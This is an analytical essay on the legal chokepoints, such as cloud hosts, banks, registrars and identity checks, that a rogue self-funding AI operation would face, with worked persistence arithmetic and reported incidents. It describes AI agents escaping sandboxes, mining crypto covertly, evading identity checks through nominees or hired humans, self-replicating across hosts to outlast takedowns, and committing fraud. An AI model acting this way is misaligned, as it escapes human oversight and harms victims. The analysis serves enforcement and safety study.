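# Legal chokepoints that a rogue AI operation would still face

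## What an AI operating outside the law would need

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, e.g. browse websites, write and run programs, sign up for services and send payments. Most agents work for somebody, who supplies the accounts and pays the bills. A rogue AI operation is an AI system, or a group of copies of one, that earns and spends resources under no human's control and breaks the law in doing so. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed case as of June 2026, according to *Signals in the Noise*, their study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control.

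The economist Peter Reuter attributed the small size of most criminal firms to the problems of operating outside the law, such as the lack of enforceable contracts, secure assets and safe staff. An AI operation without human staff would avoid some of these problems. It would still need computing power, accounts, network addresses, a way to pay and usually someone's legal identity, and all of these come from firms that courts and police can reach. A service is a legal chokepoint when so few firms supply it that the law can cut an operation off through them. Those firms, such as banks, cloud providers or domain registrars, are called gatekeepers.

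### What counts as a rogue operation

Definitions of "loss of control" vary in breadth. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), applies the term to systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in the same paper, applies it to any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Neither definition mentions money. The "self-sovereign agent" is closer to a rogue operation. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a persistent AI system that obtains the resources for its own operation and acts online without ongoing human participation. Such an agent could fund itself through legal freelance work, and it becomes a rogue operation when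 it breaks the law.

A criminal's AI tool differs from a rogue AI operation, however much of the work the tool does. Bollinger and colleagues leave AI directed by human criminals out of their study, treating it as a serious risk with its own, more developed literature. Police can arrest the person using the tool, and the arrest will often end the matter. A rogue operation has nobody to arrest, so enforcement depends mostly on its suppliers.

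An agent that exceeds its instructions is not a rogue operation as long as its owner can still stop it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) described an experimental agent that attempted unauthorized cryptocurrency mining during training. Scientific American covered an agent running on OpenAI's models that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Headlines called the second agent "rogue", but *On the Loose*, a Hyperdimensional essay on self-sovereign AI, points out that its weights (the numbers that make up the model) never left OpenAI's machines, and somebody could have shut it down as a last resort. The essay calls the agents rogue but not sovereign. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, uses "rogue AI" more strictly, only for a system that has escaped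 its servers and is acting to evade human control.

Some cases fall between a developer's tool and a rogue operation. A developer might release an agent on purpose and take a share of its earnings. Qu and colleagues describe one arrangement in which all copies of the agent draw on a wallet that the developer can empty. Because the developer can cut off their funds, agents that break the law are arguably still the developer's tool. In another arrangement, each copy keeps its own wallet and passes on only a surplus. The developer then profits but cannot stop the agents, which is much closer to a rogue operation with a human beneficiary.

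An operation of any size can meet the definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a three-degree scale: deviation (mild and easy to interrupt), bounded loss of control (severe but easy to interrupt) and strict loss of control (severe and hard to interrupt). A modest fraud business that nobody manages to shut down would be mild and hard to interrupt, a combination that the scale does not name.

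### The five dependencies

Qu and colleagues express the condition for an agent to fund itself as an inequality, which in simplified notation reads

E[R] ≥ M + T + S + X + F

where E[R] is expected revenue over some period, M the cost of running the model, T the cost of outside tools and services, S servers and storage, X transaction fees, and F the waste from failed attempts. Nearly every term on the right is a payment to a supplier. The sum has no separate term for frozen balances or for the price of a fresh identity, both of which a lawbreaking operation would have to cover as well.

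**Computing power** to run the model comes from chip sellers, large cloud companies and smaller rental firms. A company that rents out machines can see who pays, how hard the processors work and where the network traffic goes, and it can switch the machines off. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a frontier-level model needs at least eight to sixteen graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models), and seventy-two or more for some designs. Hyperdimensional treats the cost of running a model as the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI, and expects that people will have to devise most other limits.

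Many separate owners also rent out machines for cryptocurrency on decentralised networks. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that sellers advertise savings of 50–70% on one network and 70–85% against Amazon's cloud on another. The machines communicate over the public internet, which slows any job that has to pass a lot of data between them. This would slow models too large for a single machine the most.

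**Cloud and model accounts** give an agent ongoing permission to use someone else's machines or model. If the model is hosted, meaning it runs on its provider's machines, every step of the agent's reasoning reaches the provider as a request. The provider can log these requests and revoke the account, but Bollinger and colleagues note that some providers let enterprise customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs altogether. They estimate that a very active agent, producing five million output tokens (word fragments) a day, would cost around $75 a day, or some $27,000 a year. That is less than one employee would cost in most rich countries. According to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), however, crypto-native services already sell access to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without requiring an account.

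**Domains and network addresses** let customers, victims and other machines find the operation. The registrar that leases out a domain name holds whatever contact and payment details the customer gave, and it can suspend the name so that it no longer leads to the website. The website survives on its server and can reappear under another name. Network addresses usually come with the rented server or internet connection, and the company that assigned them can withdraw them. Much of this is also visible to outsiders. Bollinger and colleagues propose to look for AI systems that are spreading across machines by comparing historical domain records, public logs of security certificates and hosting data. An operation that sells only through marketplaces or messaging apps may not need a domain, but it depends on accounts with those platforms.

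**Payment rails** are the systems that move money, such as bank transfers, card networks and cryptocurrency. A bank sees the account holder, the amounts and the counterparties, and can freeze or close the account. Card payments pass through the merchant's bank, which can drop the merchant. Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls it, and Qu and colleagues stress that nobody can disable a wallet at the protocol level. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) calls acquiring cryptocurrency "virtually indistinguishable" from the ability to acquire resources. That is true only where the seller accepts cryptocurrency. For everything else, the operation needs an exchange to convert cryptocurrency into bank money, and the exchange can refuse to serve it.

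**Legal identity** is the capacity to sign a contract, hold a bank account or own a company. States grant it, company registries record it, and no AI system has it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) observes that even an agent working through a shell company or a trust depends on human directors or beneficiaries. The registry has the names on the filing and can strike the company off. Qu and colleagues point to platforms where agents can already hire people for physical tasks, and an operation could conceivably recruit its directors in a similar way.

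Two recent proposals would give agents their own identity. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would require agents to register before doing significant business and companies to verify the registration. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists what a firm should establish about an agent, including which legal person stands behind it and who can pause it. Both schemes work best on agents that disclose they are AIs. *How to Count AIs* would not change the checks on human customers, so an agent that passed for a human would face only those checks.

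### Identity checks and the ways around them

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a firm verifies a customer's identity before or while serving them. Typically the customer submits an identity document, or company papers that name the owners, and the firm compares these with other records and later watches for unusual activity. The practice began in finance as a defence against money laundering and terrorist financing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes proposals to extend it to cloud customers above a set amount of computing power. The proposals aim to control the training of frontier models, so an operation that only runs a finished model on a few servers might well stay below the threshold.

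Existing financial rules are written for human account holders. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, discusses who the customer is when an agent pays, and suggests that whoever deploys the agent should pass the identity check and tie their legal identity to the agent. A rogue operation has no such person. It has to obtain the resource another way, and its method determines who can take the resource back.

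The operation can easily buy what it needs from sellers that don't verify their customers' identities. To buy from a seller that does, it must present a forged or stolen identity, and the account lasts until somebody notices the fraud.

A rogue AI operation can rent through a nominee, a person or company that lends its legal identity to someone else. The nominee's documents are genuine, so the identity check passes without identifying the real renter. But the operation then depends on a person who may quit, go to the police or keep the money, and it cannot sue them.

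An AI could also steal computing, for instance by using another customer's cloud password. Bollinger and colleagues warn against assuming that an agent would pay for its computing legitimately. Theft avoids the identity check, but the victim receives the bill and may end the access within minutes by changing the password, so stolen computing is unreliable for a business that has to run every day.

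### Three ways to run the model

How much an operation needs from each supplier depends on where its model runs.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model, rented machines | Open-weight model, owned machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The provider's, plus an ordinary computer | Rented GPU servers | Purchased GPUs, premises, electricity |
| Model access | Revocable at any time | Downloaded files | Downloaded files |
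| Payments for running | Continuous, by use | Continuous, by the hour | Large at the start, then power and connection |
| Legal identity | Whatever the provider asks for | Whatever the host asks for | Somebody to own the hardware and sign the lease |
| What stops it | Loss of the account | Loss of the servers, if no copy runs elsewhere | Seizure, or loss of power or connection |

Domains, and the means of receiving money from customers, are much the same in all three.

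A hosted model costs little at first and is the option most exposed to detection. Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees considered traffic to the few companies that run frontier models the most reliable sign for an outside observer to watch. But volume alone proves little about who is sending the traffic, because many legitimate developers send the same kind. The provider is better placed to identify a rogue operation because it can read the requests wherever logging is on.

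If a rogue AI runs an open-weight model on rented machines, no model provider can revoke its access, but the host can still turn the machines off. The host may not know what its customer is running, particularly on hardware that keeps a computation private even from the machine's owner. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* describes such hardware as already available. Qu and colleagues call dependence on a particular host or identity-gated account the "choke point" of an agent that has money but only one place to run. They propose that the agent keep copies of its files, keys and memory so that it can start again with another host.

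Running on owned machines also removes the need for a hosting company. Bollinger and colleagues find that the external traces of a fully local agent are "close to zero", with no billing relationship and no third party able to see what it does. But the hardware needs a physical location, and someone must take delivery, plug it in, pay for the electricity and legally own it, so this set-up relies most on human helpers. Model quality is another constraint. In the first half of 2026, one software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that models on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 were "really not that smart", though better small models could change that. Stronger open-weight models need machines that are harder to buy and house unnoticed.

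### Two views of how tightly the dependencies bind

On one view, these dependencies would constrain a rogue AI operation as tightly as they constrain a human gang. Automation replaces employees, but the operation still needs suppliers. A gang that loses its bank account can carry on in cash, whereas an AI whose servers are shut down can do nothing until another machine restarts it. A copy could stay hidden in storage, but it would earn nothing there. Since the operation has no legal identity, some contract will sooner or later need a human's name, and the police can pressure that person as they would any front man. Growth increases the exposure, because more copies need more machines, accounts and payments, each of which leaves a record with some firm. The argument holds even if some gatekeepers are careless, provided that lost accounts and frozen funds cost the operation more than it can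 earn.

The opposing view is that human criminals face the same gatekeepers and buy their way past them. In crime-as-a-service markets, specialists sell other criminals ready-made accounts, money laundering and bulletproof hosting, which is server rental from providers that ignore complaints and police requests. On this view, an AI with cryptocurrency could buy the same services. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent can spread itself across providers and jurisdictions and fund itself from a wallet, so that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". In their model, a line of copies persists as long as new copies start faster than gatekeepers and police remove old ones. Each takedown (the removal of an account, server, domain or marketplace) would then cause displacement, in which the activity moves to another supplier or method. Software that can fill in forms and rebuild a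 server at any hour may also recover from a takedown more easily than a gang could.

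## Which costs of illegality automation removes

### Why illegal firms stay small

Peter Reuter and a colleague studied three illegal markets in mid-1970s New York: bookmaking, loansharking and the numbers game, a kind of lottery. They found many small, often short-lived businesses that mostly competed with one another, although official reports had long described such markets as controlled by the Mafia. One group of bookmakers had tried to fix prices but failed because it could not find and coerce every rival. In *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1983), Reuter argued that the economics of illegality would produce much the same result in other cities and for other products.

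Reuter's argument starts from three consequences of illegality. Courts will not enforce the firm's contracts, police may seize its assets whenever they find them, and everyone involved risks prison. None of these limits the firm's size directly. Reuter connects them to size by assuming that police rank participants by importance and usually let a minor figure go free if he informs on a more important one. Every employee therefore has information he could trade for his freedom, and the most valuable information leads police to the boss. Reuter calls this trade in information the "critical mediating factor".

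The boss responds by limiting what each worker knows. In Reuter's example, the workers who dilute a wholesaler's heroin go to a certain café every Thursday to hear where they will work that evening, and they may never learn the wholesaler's name. This secrecy is expensive because small, scattered work groups lose economies of scale and cost more to manage. The boss can also secure loyalty through high wages or fear, but frightened workers want extra pay for the risk of being punished for something they didn't do. Workers also demand higher wages when they have more colleagues at one location, because any of those colleagues could inform on them.

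Reuter claims that illegality makes firms smaller than they would otherwise be, but he does not predict how small. He was writing about things that customers want to buy, such as bets, loans and drugs. Fraud has victims rather than customers, so applying his theory to online fraud extends it, although all three consequences hold there as well.

### The exceptions: side sales and brotherhoods

Paoli (2002), in *The paradoxes of organized crime*, restates the theory in two parts. Illegal firms work "without the state", so they have no courts to protect their property or agreements and must rely on trust built through repeated deals. They also work "against the state", which may arrest them at any time. Her test case is the Colombian cocaine "cartels" of the 1980s and 1990s, which she describes as loose combinations of small family firms that pooled their shipments so that no single seizure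 would ruin any of them. The Medellín group fell apart soon after its leader, Pablo Escobar, died.

Paoli allows two main exceptions, large legal companies and mafias. Large legal companies sometimes sell arms or cigarettes illegally, but they grew large in the legal market and their illegal sales are usually a sideline. Mafia groups such as the Sicilian Cosa Nostra and the Japanese Yakuza admit members through rituals that make them brothers for life, obliged to help each other and to obey. This bond, backed by violence, creates the trust that illegal markets otherwise lack. Blood families can do the same on a smaller scale.

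Relying on kinship limits whom mafias can recruit. A family has a limited number of members, and a ritual brotherhood binds only people who already share a culture, so mafias often lack specialists. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Sicilian and Calabrian groups relied on outside financiers to launder their drug money and lost considerable sums in some of those deals. These bonds also don't guarantee loyalty. By June 1996, more than 430 members of the Sicilian mafia had become witnesses for the state.

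Copies of one AI model could in theory form a brotherhood without these costs, but their common origin does not guarantee loyalty. The operation can add a copy wherever it can rent a machine, and each copy has whatever specialist knowledge the model has. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that would break the law for the person they serve, and O'Keefe described them as "perfectly loyal" in a Lawfare podcast. That concept assumes a human principal, whereas the copies in a rogue operation would have to be loyal to each other or to a shared goal. Copies that start out identical may diverge once they have different memories and tasks.

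### Wages and supervision

Labour is by far the largest cost of most illegal goods, according to Reuter, and the pay compensates workers more for risk than for time. Heroin could sell on the street for up to a hundred times its price where it was produced, and most of the difference went to the people who distributed it. An operation that uses copies of a model doesn't have to pay them for the risk of prison. Qu and colleagues cite one developer's figure of about a dollar an hour for running its model as an agent. If an operation's work is entirely digital, automation could therefore remove most of its wage bill.

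Much crime is only partly digital. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a street gang that uses computers to order drugs, instruct its members and transfer money. Software could take over those tasks, but somebody would still have to carry the drugs. Qu and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a drug business by hiring people to distribute the drugs. These workers would presumably want the same risk premium as any other dealer, and perhaps more, since their employer could not protect them.

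Shirking is a smaller problem for an AI operation than for a gang. Criminal employers struggle to supervise people who work in hiding, and they avoid written records because the police could find them. Copies of an AI do not steal or skip work, but they do make mistakes. Qu and colleagues observe that agents build on their own earlier output, so a small error near the start can spoil a long job. Another copy can check the work, which is cheaper than a human supervisor but less reliable if both copies miss the same errors. The operation also has to keep records, because its copies work from stored notes and instructions, while a human bookmaker can memorize some of this information.

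Automation also makes distance less of an obstacle. Reuter expected illegal firms to stay within one metropolitan area, partly because a boss cannot watch agents in another city and telephones are easy to tap. Copies of an AI in several countries can follow the same instructions and exchange encrypted messages. But Reuter also reasoned that working in many places attracts the attention of more police forces, and automation does not change that.

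### The arithmetic of informants

Informing matters most to Reuter's theory, and a simple calculation shows why it limits size. Call anyone who knows enough to lead the police to the operation an insider. Suppose that each insider has a 2% chance of informing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* insiders informs is then

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If each insider independently has a 2% chance of exposing a gang, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with 5 insiders and 64% with 50. The 2% is invented, but at any such rate a gang that hires more people becomes more likely to be exposed, even if each recruit is as loyal as the last.

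Now suppose that copies of a model replace the staff and that the operation needs only three human suppliers. One might lend his name to a company, another might turn cryptocurrency into bank money, and the third might pass identity checks on video. At the same 2% risk per person, the chance of exposure is about 6%, which is much lower than for the gang of 50 but only modestly lower than for the gang of 5. This assumes that the operation can keep the same three people and that they are as loyal as gang members.

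| Operation | People who could inform | Yearly chance for each | Chance that at least one informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gang | 5 | 2% | 10% |
| Large gang | 50 | 2% | 64% |
| AI with three lasting suppliers | 3 | 2% | 6% |
| AI that replaces all three every quarter | 12 | 2% | 22% |
| AI with three less loyal suppliers | 3 | 10% | 27% |

Strangers recruited online may well be less loyal than a gang's members, who often have family ties to the boss or reason to fear him. If each of the three suppliers had a 3.3% chance of informing, the AI operation would be as exposed as the small gang. It would be as exposed as the large gang if each supplier's chance were nearly 29%.

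The bigger advantage comes with growth, because an AI operation could in principle add copies while keeping the same three suppliers, whereas a gang adds insiders as it expands. The size of this advantage depends on how many copies each human can support. If every ten copies needed another person's name on an account, an operation with 500 copies would need 50 such people, and its exposure would return to 64%.

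An AI at the top also changes what an informant can offer. Police offer leniency to reach a more important offender, but here the more important participant is software. A nominee could provide passwords, wallet addresses or the location of a server, and the police might want these badly. But a prosecutor might prefer to convict the nominee, the only human within reach. If suppliers expected this, they would have less reason to come forward.

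The calculation leaves out people outside the firm. Reuter notes that most investigations of illegal firms start with customers, because they are numerous, have little loyalty and take few precautions. Victims of fraud have even more reason to complain, and replacing staff with AI does not reduce the number of victims.

It also leaves out suppliers who work for the police. Marijuana importers used to hire independent pilots, and drug agencies exploited this by setting up their own air services. Police could likewise pose as nominees or money changers. An AI operation that has no staff but buys many services would give them plenty of openings, and distrust is already common in criminal markets.

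### Copies and logs as evidence

An operation with no human staff could still have informants inside it. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle and that the digital environments they share should allow it. If developers built this ability into their models, a copy working for the operation might report it without being offered leniency. A rogue operation would presumably avoid or retrain such a model if it noticed the behaviour in time.

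A more ordinary danger is that police seize a machine. Investigators may learn more from a seized server than from an arrested employee, who can refuse to talk and may not remember much. The server may hold the copy's instructions, its notes on past work, its messages to other copies and the keys to its wallets. If the files are readable, investigators could also start the copy, question it, reset it and try again repeatedly. They would learn only what the copy had access to, and encryption could keep them out entirely. The operation could also ration information among its copies, much as Reuter's wholesaler did among his workers. But copies that have little information about each other coordinate less well, so secrecy would again make the operation somewhat less efficient.

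If the model runs on its provider's machines, the provider may already have the records. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) expects courts to use chat logs as evidence against people who direct agents to commit crimes. He reads the *New York Times* case against Microsoft as a precedent for court orders to preserve such logs. A rogue operation would have no user to convict, but its logs could show which accounts it had used and which suppliers and victims it had dealt with.

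O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI henchmen would be willing to destroy or fabricate evidence, possibly in ways harder to detect than a human's. A rogue operation might do the same on machines it controls, but it could not tamper with the host's billing records or a bank's list of transfers without breaking into those firms too.

Copies of the same model may also share weaknesses, whereas a trick that works on one human employee may not work on the next. If each of fifty workers has a 2% chance of betraying the operation, the chance of at least one betrayal is 64% for people who act independently, but only 2% in the extreme case of copies that always react alike. In that case, though, if one copy betrays the operation, all fifty do, so the expected number of betrayals is one for both groups.

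Whether separate or shared failures are worse depends on whether a single failure can bring the operation down. It often can for a gang, since one witness can identify the boss. An AI operation whose copies know little about each other could survive the loss of one copy but not of all. Investigators can make a shared failure more likely by finding a message that gets one copy to reveal its wallet keys, then sending it to every other copy they can reach.

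### Hiring humans

RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, launched on 1 February 2026 and pays workers in cryptocurrency, as Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* reports. The company has since moved on to live deployments, including an AI-managed laundromat, according to its profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor.

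*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 job offers publicly visible on the platform on 20 February. About a third (99) came in through software connections rather than the website. People use such connections too, so this does not prove that an AI posted the offers on its own initiative. But the timing suggests automation, since one account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds between them.

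Some of the offers were for things a rogue operation would lack. One paid $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. Another sought up to 100 people to create email and phone accounts at $12–15 each. Several offered a few dollars in cryptocurrency to anyone who would register with an exchange and complete its identity check. The median price across all offers was $25 per worker. Mehta and Deshkumar attribute the account-creation offers to human operators, so they are evidence that these services are for sale, but not that AI systems are buying them.

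Few of the places on offer were filled despite the low prices. The study reports that requesters filled 0.8% of the 12,049 places, although its count of 295 filled places would make it 2.4%. Requesters also marked 35 jobs as completed without formally taking on a worker. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a job and sent proof, but received neither an acceptance nor any money. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who also earned nothing. The study's figures cover the platform's first three weeks, and a more established market might fill far more jobs. Still, unpaid workers have little reason to keep quiet about what they did.

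Hired workers may not know that they are helping with a crime. Krook describes how an AI agent could divide a plan into harmless-looking errands and give each to a different person. Lawyers call someone who commits a criminal act without knowing it an innocent agent. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife. If an AI takes Saunders's place, a court has nobody to convict, because software cannot be prosecuted.

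Dividing the work this way rations information as Reuter described, and an AI could do it cheaply. Workers on RentAHuman could not tell what kind of employer they had, because the platform's records listed the poster as "human" for 300 of the 303 offers, including every offer that came in through a software connection. A worker who knows so little cannot expose much. But an innocent worker has no crime of his own to hide, so he can answer a detective's questions freely, and he may be able to supply an address, a payment record or the name on an account.

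Krook notes that wilful ignorance may be enough to make workers who suspect the truth guilty, and that a court can convict a worker even when it cannot convict whoever gave him the task. He would go further and hold workers strictly liable, i.e. without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. Such a rule would probably raise the price of hired help and give the police something to bargain with. It could also deter workers from reporting a job they had already done.

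The platform itself can refuse suspicious jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging any offer that moves the conversation to a private messaging app. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 offers, only one of them wrongly. But Mehta and Deshkumar tested the rules on offers they had already read and classified, and they accept that a careful poster could reword an offer to get past the rules.

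### Contracts, credit and a public name

A rogue AI operation cannot rely on courts to enforce its contracts. Automation removes most of the need for contracts within the operation, because copies of the AI work without negotiating pay or terms of employment. It does not make agreements with outsiders any easier to enforce, so the operation still has little recourse against, for example, a nominee who keeps the company's money.

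Blockchains offer a partial substitute. *The Agent Economy* proposes them as a way for agents to settle payments without trusting each other. A program on a blockchain can hold a payment and release it when a condition is met. This works well if software can verify the condition, such as a swap of digital tokens, but badly for a promise to remain a company's director until next year. RentAHuman also holds payments in escrow, but that did not help workers whose applications the requester never accepted.

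Criminals without access to courts often settle disputes by violence or the threat of it. An AI without a body can't commit violence itself, but it might hire people to do so, with all the risks of hiring humans, or make threats that don't depend on physical force. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an agent that extorts cryptocurrency from a teenager by email, using fabricated images. That agent works for a group of criminals, but a rogue operation could conceivably use the same method on a supplier who cheated it.

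Reuter suggests that lack of credit may be the most important limit on the growth of illegal firms. Such a firm has no audited books, and its lender cannot go to court to recover the collateral. The loan is in effect a personal loan to the boss, who may be in prison when it falls due. Careful borrowers cannot prove that they are careful, so lenders charge everybody a high rate and the careful ones stop borrowing. An AI operation has most of these problems too. It could show a lender the public record of its cryptocurrency wallet, which is better evidence than a criminal's word, but that record would also help the police.

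However, an operation may not need much credit if it can grow in small steps. Bollinger and colleagues estimated that running a very active agent costs $75 a day. If each copy earned $100 a day, it would save $25 a day and have $2,250 after 90 days, enough to run a second copy for a month. If every copy did the same, one would become sixteen in about a year without a loan. The earnings are invented, and the example ignores seizures and the limited number of customers or victims. But it shows that Reuter's constraint matters less when each added unit of capacity is cheap. He made a similar point about heroin importers, who could double their capital with one successful shipment and so had little need for lenders.

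Building a public name is as hard for an AI operation as for a gang. Advertising tells the police whom to look for, and an illegal firm cannot sue anyone who copies its brand. Reuter's loanshark tells his customers that they are borrowing "Fat Tony's money" to make them fear violence if they inform on him, but this also gives them a name to pass on to the police. An AI can use a digital signature to prove that it is the same seller as last month, so counterfeiting is less of a problem. But the longer it keeps one identity, the more evidence accumulates about it, and dropping the identity means losing the reputation.

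Operating through a legal company, like those Paoli describes, may avoid several of these limits at once. A registered business can advertise, borrow and sue, and it could carry on some illegal trade alongside its legal business. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user asks an agent to make lots of money, and the agent hires people online to set up a company and runs it as a pyramid scheme. But using a company also makes the operation more dependent on human directors and on gatekeepers such as banks.

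Automation almost entirely removes one disadvantage of illegality, which is a firm's dependence on its founder. An illegal firm is worth little without its founder, because his contacts and reputation leave with him, and he may be killed or imprisoned at any time. Reuter saw this as a reason for such firms to stay small, since many would need longer to grow than one criminal career allows. An AI operation would lose machines and perhaps money in a takedown, but it could restart from a saved copy with the same memory and passwords, so it would not have to find a successor.

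### Prison, running costs and servers

The prospect of years in prison deters many people from crime, but it would not directly affect an AI, which has no body to lock up. If police delete one copy and another survives elsewhere, the operation may lose only the work since the last backup. A model might still be trained to avoid lawbreaking, and one that pursued profit would take the likely loss of money and machines into account.

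Money is therefore a more natural target. Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal status, under which a court could fine them or require them to carry insurance. They also discuss attaching these duties to an agent's funds so that authorities could freeze or seize the money. An agent already breaking the law would be unlikely to volunteer for such a scheme, but seizing its funds would still hurt it more than it would hurt most people, because it needs money to keep running.

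When a gang lies low, its members can go home, take other jobs or live with relatives, and they remember their contacts at no cost. An AI operation that stops paying loses its machines. At $75 a day each, fifty active copies cost $3,750 a day, so savings of $100,000 would last less than four weeks without income. If the operation shut down 49 of them, the same money would run the last one for more than three and a half years. Deleting copies also avoids a risk that a gang takes when it dismisses members, who could sell its secrets.

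Even the last copy of an AI needs a server to run on. A dealer who loses his phone and his flat can still walk to a friend's house, but before an AI loses its last machine, it must have another copy running elsewhere or a service set up to start one automatically. A fresh download of an open-weight model would not contain the operation's memory, list of suppliers or passwords. If the only wallet key was on the lost machine, the operation also loses access to its money.

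## How tight a chokepoint must be to stop an operation

A rogue AI operation can lose servers, accounts and money every week and still continue if it replaces them quickly enough. Whether it can depends on what it earns, what a replacement costs and how long each account lasts. Qu and colleagues give two conditions, one for an agent's budget and one for the survival of its copies, and place them on a four-level scale from ordinary software to an agent nobody controls.

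### Four levels of independence

At the first level, a human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, computing and means of payment, and can stop the agent by revoking its passwords. An agent reaches the second level when it holds its own money and its expected revenue at least covers its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still runs in one place, so its host can stop it however much money it has.

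A third-level agent copies itself to new machines and passes on its keys, instructions and memory. Qu and colleagues call the resulting line of copies a lineage. It persists when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the number of new copies that start working per day and λ_takedown the number removed per day. If a lineage has 20 copies and each lasts ten days on average, it loses two a day and must start more than two a day to grow.

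At the fourth level, the lineage also tries new methods and goes back to the old one if results don't improve. This ability could determine how long a lineage lasts, because gatekeepers learn too. If every copy opens accounts with the same trick and banks learn to recognise it, the banks will start closing all the accounts sooner. A fourth-level lineage could look for another trick, although Qu and colleagues accept that agents which modify themselves often break something that used to work.

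### A worked example

The two conditions are connected because new copies cost money and takedowns limit the time available to earn it. In an invented example, an instance (one running copy) earns $60 a day and pays $30 for computing, which leaves $30 a day until its host eventually closes the account.

Suppose first that the instance survives the closure because it has a backup and can buy a replacement account for $40. It breaks even when an account lasts 40/30 = 1.33 days on average.

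Now suppose that an instance ends when it loses its account, and that a new one costs $130, including the account, a deposit and the set-up. At $30 a day, an instance that saves everything needs 130/30 = 4.33 days to fund one successor. The lineage therefore grows only if instances last longer than that, which makes the budget and persistence conditions the same.

| Average life of an account | Daily profit if the instance can replace its account | Successors funded if the instance dies with its account |
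|---|---|---|
| 1 day | –$10 | 0.23 |
| 1.33 days | $0 | 0.31 |
| 3 days | $17 | 0.69 |
| 4.33 days | $21 | 1.00 |
| 10 days | $26 | 2.31 |

If accounts last three days on average, an operation that can replace them makes a steady profit, while one whose instances are lost when their accounts close shrinks. A hundred such instances would fund 69 successors, those would fund 48, and after ten generations two or three would be left. Each instance still takes in twice what it pays for computing until it is cut off. If the host is equally likely to close an account on any day, about 24% of instances last 4.33 days, long enough to earn back the price of a successor. Enforcement can therefore shrink a population even if some instances are profitable and some take longer to find.

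The threshold of 4.33 days also assumes that an instance's savings outlive it, for example in a wallet that other copies can open. If the savings disappear with the instance, money set aside towards an unfinished purchase is wasted. With the same random closures, the average account life then has to be about 6.25 days, almost two days longer.

### Prices, lifetimes and margins

For instances that die with their accounts, a single ratio determines the outcome:

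successors per instance = daily margin × average life ÷ cost of a new instance

Raising the cost of a new instance and shortening its life therefore have similar effects. At an average life of ten days, each instance funds 2.31 successors. Doubling the cost to $260 halves that number to 1.15, and so does closing accounts after five days. To make the lineage shrink with one measure, gatekeepers would have to bring the average life below 4.33 days or the cost above $300. They could also combine weaker measures. Raising the cost to $160 leaves 1.88 successors, but also cutting the average life to five days leaves 0.94.

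The margin is the most sensitive of the three, because it is the difference between two larger numbers. If revenue fell 28%, from $60 to $43 a day, the margin would fall from $30 to $13, and an instance that lasts ten days could not replace itself. Hyperdimensional predicts that self-funding agents will compete for online gig work until the pay barely covers their running costs. With a margin of $3 a day, an instance would need more than 43 days to fund a successor, so even slow enforcement would be enough to stop it.

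The essay also expects many agents to turn to crime because it sometimes pays better. An instance that made $300 a day from fraud, with the same computing bill, would need less than twelve hours. Checks that stop a marginal business may hardly affect a lucrative one, unless the fraud gets accounts closed faster, for example because victims complain. How long gatekeepers leave criminal accounts open and how much agents earn need to be measured.

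### Small lineages and large ones

A lineage that meets the persistence condition can still die out through bad luck, especially at the start. If instances last ten days on average and each starts a new one every 4.33 days on average, with both events random and independent, a lineage that begins with one instance has a 43% chance of dying out. The chance falls to 1.5% for a lineage that begins with five. A takedown in an operation's first weeks is therefore far more effective than one that removes the same number of instances later.

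Growth at these rates could not last. The lineage would double about every five days, and one instance would have more than ten billion descendants within six months. Long before that, customers would become scarce, accounts would get more expensive, or gatekeepers would notice the operation and close accounts sooner.

Suppose that the average life of an instance, in days, is 100 divided by the number of instances in the lineage, so that it falls from ten days with 10 instances to two days with 50. The lineage would then grow or shrink until it had about 23 instances, where the average life is 4.33 days.

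This clarifies the claim by Qu and colleagues that centralised control affects how common such agents are, but not whether they exist. If gatekeepers pay less attention to small operations, a small lineage can last indefinitely while a large one cannot. But the claim does not follow from the persistence condition, because a lineage disappears if its instances fund fewer than one successor each at every size. Only a new release or escape could then start another.

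### Uneven income

Most instances of a rogue AI can go broke even when their expected revenue exceeds their costs. For example, an instance with a 10% chance each day of receiving $600 earns $60 a day on average. If it pays $30 a day for computing and has $130 in savings, it can afford four days, and the chance that no payment arrives in that time is 66%. With $600 in savings, enough for twenty days, the chance of going broke before the first payment falls to 12%.

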